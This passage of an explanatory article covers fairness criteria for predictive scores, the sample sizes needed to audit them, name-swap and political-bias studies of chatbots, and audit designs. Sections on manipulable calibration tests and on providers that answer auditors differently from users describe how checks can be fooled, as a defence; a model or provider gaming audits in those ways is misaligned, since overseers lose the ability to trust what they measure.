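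The proof applies to scores, and decisions based on them are less constrained. The groups in the earlier lending example have these same base rates, and the lender could keep calibrated scores and still approve half of each group by using a threshold of 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B. But 80% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 60% in group B.

### The theorem about calibration and errors

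A better-known result concerns a different pair of properties. It came from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended equally often.

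Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both sides could not have what they wanted. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. To see why, let y be the average score of people who repay and x that of people who default, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration fixes each group's overall average at its base rate, so

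$$0.6\,y + 0.4\,x = 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4\,y + 0.6\,x = 0.4.$$

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and giving everyone the base rate as a score would satisfy them. In the lending example, calibrated scores among people who repay average 0.69 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

Perfect prediction resolves this conflict but not the one between calibration and parity. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) give short proofs for every pair. They define parity and balance more strictly, requiring equal score distributions, not just equal averages. When base rates differ, the following scores remain possible.

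| Properties required together | Scores that have both |
|---|---|
| Calibration and parity | None |
| Calibration and balance among people with the same outcome | Only perfect scores |
| Parity and balance among people with the same outcome | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |

### Which property should yield?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for keeping calibration. He imagines that each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is assigned at random to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. A predictor ignores the rooms and predicts heads for any coin labelled above 0.5. No predictor could be more accurate, yet it predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B, and its error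 rates also differ between the rooms. Only calibration holds however the coins are distributed between the rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the other statistical criteria he considers is necessary for a predictor to be fair.

Hedden grants that the example is limited because rooms don't affect people's coins in the way that race and sex affect people's lives. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply is that the argument does not apply to most machine-learning systems in use.

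Hu (2024) raises a different objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputing the usual reason for valuing calibration, which is that a calibrated score means the same for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, so a score calibrated by race may still be wrong on average for young people or city dwellers. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group. Hu extends the objection to other group criteria, so it weakens calibration's special status without supporting parity. Multicalibration reduces the problem for any groups an overseer can list.

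Parity has a practical advantage in that it needs no record of outcomes. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, says many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason, but advises checking whether base rates differ before enforcing it. US employment guidelines contain a loose version, under which an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's. The lender's unconstrained approval rates of 37.5% and 62.5% have a ratio of 0.6, which would fail this test. Passing would not prove that the lender had chosen well within each group. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes a classifier that selects 60% of both men and women but rejects half of the qualified women.

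The moral case for parity depends on why the base rates differ. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) gives two counterexamples to the view that parity is required exactly when unjust social conditions or measurement errors cause the differences between groups. Injustice and measurement error are still worth separating because they affect calibration differently.

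Suppose half of each group would do a job well, but biased supervisors record good performance for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Scores calibrated to these records are on average ten points too high for A and ten too low for B. The correct average is 50% for both groups, so the overseer should choose equal averages over calibration to the records. Now suppose the records are accurate and unequal schooling caused the difference. The calibrated scores are then correct, and equalising them would hide the effect of the schooling. An employer who wants equal hiring rates can set a different threshold for each group, and Hedden likewise suggests changing decisions or social conditions before changing the predictor. The records are identical in both cases, so the overseer could not tell which case applies by collecting more of them.

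## How can an overseer check a distributional property?

Once an overseer has chosen a target, checking a model against it means counting outputs, and small gaps take a great deal of counting. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a model approves two groups equally often. If the true approval rates are p_A and p_B, the number of cases needed from each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}.$$

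The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it is real. For rates of 49% and 51%, n is about 9,800 cases per group. Halving the gap quadruples n, so a one-point gap near 50% requires about 39,200 cases per group. A ten-point gap requires about 390.

Checking calibration takes many cases for the same reason. To tell whether events with a 70% forecast happen 70% or 68% of the time, an overseer needs about 4,100 forecasts at that level. Rare faults take even more cases to compare. If a model insults 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another, an overseer needs about 23,500 cases per group to detect the difference, even though one rate is double the other.

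Small groups require even larger samples, because a random sample contains few of their members. Detecting the two-point gap takes about 19,600 people in total if the groups are equally large, 54,500 if one group is 10% of the population, and 495,000 if it is 1%. Groups defined by a combination of traits can easily be that small. If two traits each occur independently in 10% of people, only 1% have both.

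An overseer who checks many intersections also has to guard against chance findings. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups and 780 pairs. If all the true rates were equal, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 39 false alarms. Dividing the 5% level by 780 for each test solves that problem but triples the number of cases needed, to about 29,000 per group.

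### Matched prompts

Developers can reduce these numbers with matched prompts, like the résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, because other differences between prompts cancel out. Suppose 4% of pairs favour group A, 2% favour group B, and the two answers are equally good in the rest. The gap is again two points, but about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a large study of this kind, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The researchers took first messages from real chats and generated new answers to them, changing only the user's name. The names were typical of women or men and of four racial and ethnic groups. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs to look for harmful stereotypes.

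One request was for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time to a user called Anthony, and about half the time to a user called Ashley. A single pair of answers is weak evidence of a difference, because even if both users got each kind of project half the time, a quarter of the pairs would match the stereotype by chance, with engineering for Anthony and education for Ashley.

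The researchers therefore subtract the pairs that go the other way. Let f be the share of answers to women that suggest education projects, and m the same share for men. If the grader marks every mixed pair as a stereotype in one direction or the other, the score is

$$f(1-m) - m(1-f) = f - m,$$

which is exactly the gap between the two groups' rates. Labels on single pairs can thus measure a distributional property, provided that someone averages them.

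When the researchers told the grader, GPT-4o, which answer had gone to which group, it marked nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups fixed this. On gender, GPT-4o then agreed with human raters about the direction of the stereotype in 90% of a sample of 50 pairs. Agreement was lower for race, and only 42% for comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

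OpenAI reports harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains for older models. Requests for stories had the highest rate. Answer quality did not differ between groups. These results cover only the effect of the name. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people from different groups also write in different styles and about different topics, and that swapping names cannot reveal unequal treatment caused by those differences.

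Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the same design to politics. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair are the same kind of request written from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

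Anthropic treats the top four as similar, and the grading is too uncertain to rank them. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of pairs, and human graders disagreed on 15% in a similar test. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded neutral but did not do what the user asked. The setups also differed, since the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

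The even-handedness score also lacks the subtraction in OpenAI's study. A pair counts against a model whichever side gets the weaker answer, so a model whose weaker answers are split evenly between the two sides scores as badly as one whose weaker answers all go to the same side.

### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass?

With enough data, an overseer can establish that a forecaster is calibrated, but calibration doesn't show that the forecaster has any information about the individual events. For example, a forecaster that always gives the long-run chance of rain is calibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster doesn't need even that long-run rate. If it can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can become calibrated on any sequence of events without information about what produces them.

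Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how this works for an easier test, which compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. The forecaster keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. It forecasts 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the total is negative and 0% whenever it is positive. The total is therefore +0.5 or −0.5 after every day. After 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

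A full calibration test would catch this forecaster because the test checks each forecast value separately. But no fixed forecasting rule passes the full test on every sequence. For example, if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

Choosing the forecast at random avoids this problem, as long as the weather cannot depend on the day's draw. The forecaster finds two neighbouring values, say 40% and 41%, where rain has been more common than forecast at 40% and less common than forecast at 41%. If it rains, forecasting 40% makes that value's record worse, while forecasting 41% makes that value's record better. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. The forecaster picks between the two values with odds set so that the expected changes nearly cancel.

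Tougher tests have the same problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far, if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would rarely fail it. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends this result to tests based on an infinite record of day-by-day forecasts. The only condition is that the test is "Borel", a technical requirement met by any test an overseer could run in practice.

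In this argument, the test is a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster knew the opponent's method, it could state the true probabilities and would pass. In a game of this kind, a player who can do well against each method separately also has a single randomised strategy that does about as well against all of them, so a forecaster that doesn't know the opponent's method can use that strategy.

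These theorems are less of a concern for language models because the strategy relies on a running record of outcomes, and a model that answers separate questions does not normally see how its earlier forecasts turned out. The constant forecast is a more realistic concern for such a model.

The theorems also don't apply to some tests. One kind requires the forecaster to state a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history, including forecasts like "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni explain that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing some of these tests, because the tester can use the data so far to judge predictions about situations that have not arisen. A model with fixed weights is in principle such a theory, since anyone with access can query it for the forecasts it would make after events that have not happened.

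An overseer can more practically compare forecasters on a proper score. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) split the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies. The refinement part measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, so it is low only if the forecaster can tell days when the event is likely from days when it is unlikely. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half.

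| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20%, on the right days | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% or 10%, on the right days | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The first forecaster passes a calibration test and the third fails it, although the third is far more useful. The Brier score ranks them correctly. By the same reasoning as for approval rates, about 56 days of scores are enough to show that the second forecaster beats the first.

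This is consistent with the theorems, which cover only tests that rarely fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A rule such as "pass anyone with a Brier score below 0.20" would fail that forecaster in a place where each day's outcome is a coin toss. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions.

Miscalibration is also the easier fault to fix. Foster and Hart give a procedure that corrects any forecaster's predictions as outcomes arrive, so that the long-run Brier score falls to the refinement part or lower. It would lower the third forecaster's score from 0.17 to 0.16 but could not improve the first's.

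### Audits of a provider that may cheat

These checks are reliable only if the overseer sees the answers that ordinary users get. A provider that treats an auditor's queries differently from everyone else's can pass a parity audit without treating its users any more equally. Parity is especially vulnerable to this because it depends only on decisions, with no outcomes to check them against.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors collect their own cases with known correct answers. A provider that alters its decisions to equalise the groups' rates will usually get some cases wrong, so an auditor who knows the right answers can test for honesty as well as parity. The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because a provider that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest.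 The method also assumes that the provider's real model is accurate enough to pass the honesty test. Otherwise, the auditor would accuse an honest provider.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, hide which queries count. The audit has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, and the provider records its model's decision on all of them.
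2. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those decisions by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
3. The auditor computes the parity gap on the subset. It also compares a few of the decisions with answers obtained elsewhere, for instance through the provider's public service.

Because the provider can't tell which cases matter, any falsification has to extend over the whole set, with a margin for the luck of the draw. If a share s of the decisions is false, and a check query goes unrecognised with probability q, then k checks catch the provider with probability

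$$1 - (1 - q s)^k.$$

With q = 0.8 and 50 checks, this is 87% if 5% of the decisions are false, but only 33% if 1% are.

In calculations on three datasets, hiding the subset often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The cryptography adds at most a few seconds per query, even for very large databases. But detection remained very unlikely on a set of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, because a provider can change a small group's rate with only a few false decisions. The figures assume a provider that wants an 80% chance of passing. A provider that accepted a greater risk of failing would need a smaller margin, and the checks would catch it less often.

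The protocol works only if a regulator can require the provider to take part. It also needs a set of cases that represents the real users, and check queries that the provider cannot recognise.

### Proofs from an untrusted party

An overseer can also use the provider's knowledge without trusting the provider. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* who knows a distribution makes a claim about it, and a *verifier* with only a few samples asks questions that would probably expose a lying prover. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of such proofs for distributions to Chiesa and Gur (2018).

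For a distribution over N possible outcomes, estimating how many of them actually occur, the distribution's entropy, or its distance from an even spread takes nearly N samples without a prover's help. Du and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Herman and Rothblum that a verifier can check a prover's claim about any of these quantities with about √N samples. For a million outcomes, ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about a thousand samples instead of nearly a million.

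The square root arises because the verifier relies on repeated outcomes to judge how many different outcomes the model is using. A thousand draws from a million equally likely outcomes contain 0.5 matching pairs on average, and a hundred draws contain 0.005. With so few repeats, the verifier cannot tell whether the model is using a million outcomes or half a million.

A prover cannot reduce the number of samples a verifier needs to check that a distribution is perfectly even. The verifier already knows what an even distribution looks like, so it could work out an honest prover's replies by itself. If a proof needed fewer than about √N samples, the verifier could run it alone and test evenness with that few samples, which is known to be impossible.

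*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 23 November 2026) shows that the opposite claim is easy to prove. Suppose a model should pick evenly among a million reference numbers but uses only half of them, and a critic who knows which half wants to prove it. The overseer secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it shows the critic a number from the model, and on tails, a number drawn evenly from the full million. The critic must then say where the number came from.

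The critic says "model" whenever the number is in the half that the model uses. This guess is always right for the model's numbers and right half the time for the others, so the critic wins 75% of rounds. If the model picked evenly, the two kinds of number would look the same, and no critic could win more than half the rounds on average. Over 50 rounds, the critic should win 37 or 38 times, compared with 25 by guessing at random. In general, when the total variation distance between the two distributions is d, the best possible success rate is (1 + d)/2. The number of rounds needed to detect the difference depends on d but not on the number of outcomes.

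The paper also covers cases with several provers. Suppose two companies each know only their own distribution and want to prove that the two differ. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the distributions, draws a sample from it, and asks the first company how probable that sample is under its own distribution. It then passes the sample and the reply to the second company, which compares the reply with the probability under its own distribution and guesses where the sample came from. The overseer again needs only a constant number of samples, whereas an overseer working alone would need on the order of 10,000 for a million possible outcomes. A more elaborate version limits what each company learns about the other's data.

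Canonne and colleagues note that the √N requirement for verifying evenness still holds when several provers know the same distribution. An overseer therefore needs more samples to verify a developer's proof that a model's outputs are evenly spread than to verify a critic's proof that they are not.

Parity has only two outcomes, approve and refuse, so the number of outputs an auditor has to judge depends on the size of the gap instead. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies this case. An auditor working alone has to judge a number of outputs proportional to 1/g² to detect an error of g in a claimed rate. With the model owner's help, the number is proportional to 1/g.

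In the simplest version, the owner judges every output in a large sample and reports each result, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. If the reported share is wrong by two percentage points, at least 2% of the reported results must be false, and an auditor who rechecks 150 has a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. This reduces the number of cases the auditor must judge, but Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor must still collect about 1/g² real cases unless both sides accept artificial cases from a public generator. If they do, the certificate provides little evidence about real users unless the artificial cases resemble theirs.

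The auditor and the owner must also judge outputs in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that works if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the auditor and the owner. If the two disagreed on 8% of cases, as the two graders of political answers did, the auditor could detect only errors of more than 16 points.

These protocols are still far from practical for auditing a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a ten-token answer has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms, so taking √N samples is infeasible unless someone first sorts the answers into a few categories. The guessing game is more practical, because the work it requires doesn't grow with N and a developer can compute the probability of any given text under its own model. But the verifier's samples must come from the model that people use, and a provider that controls all access to that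 model could supply samples from another one. Couteau and colleagues likewise assume that the owner cannot change the model after learning the audit cases.
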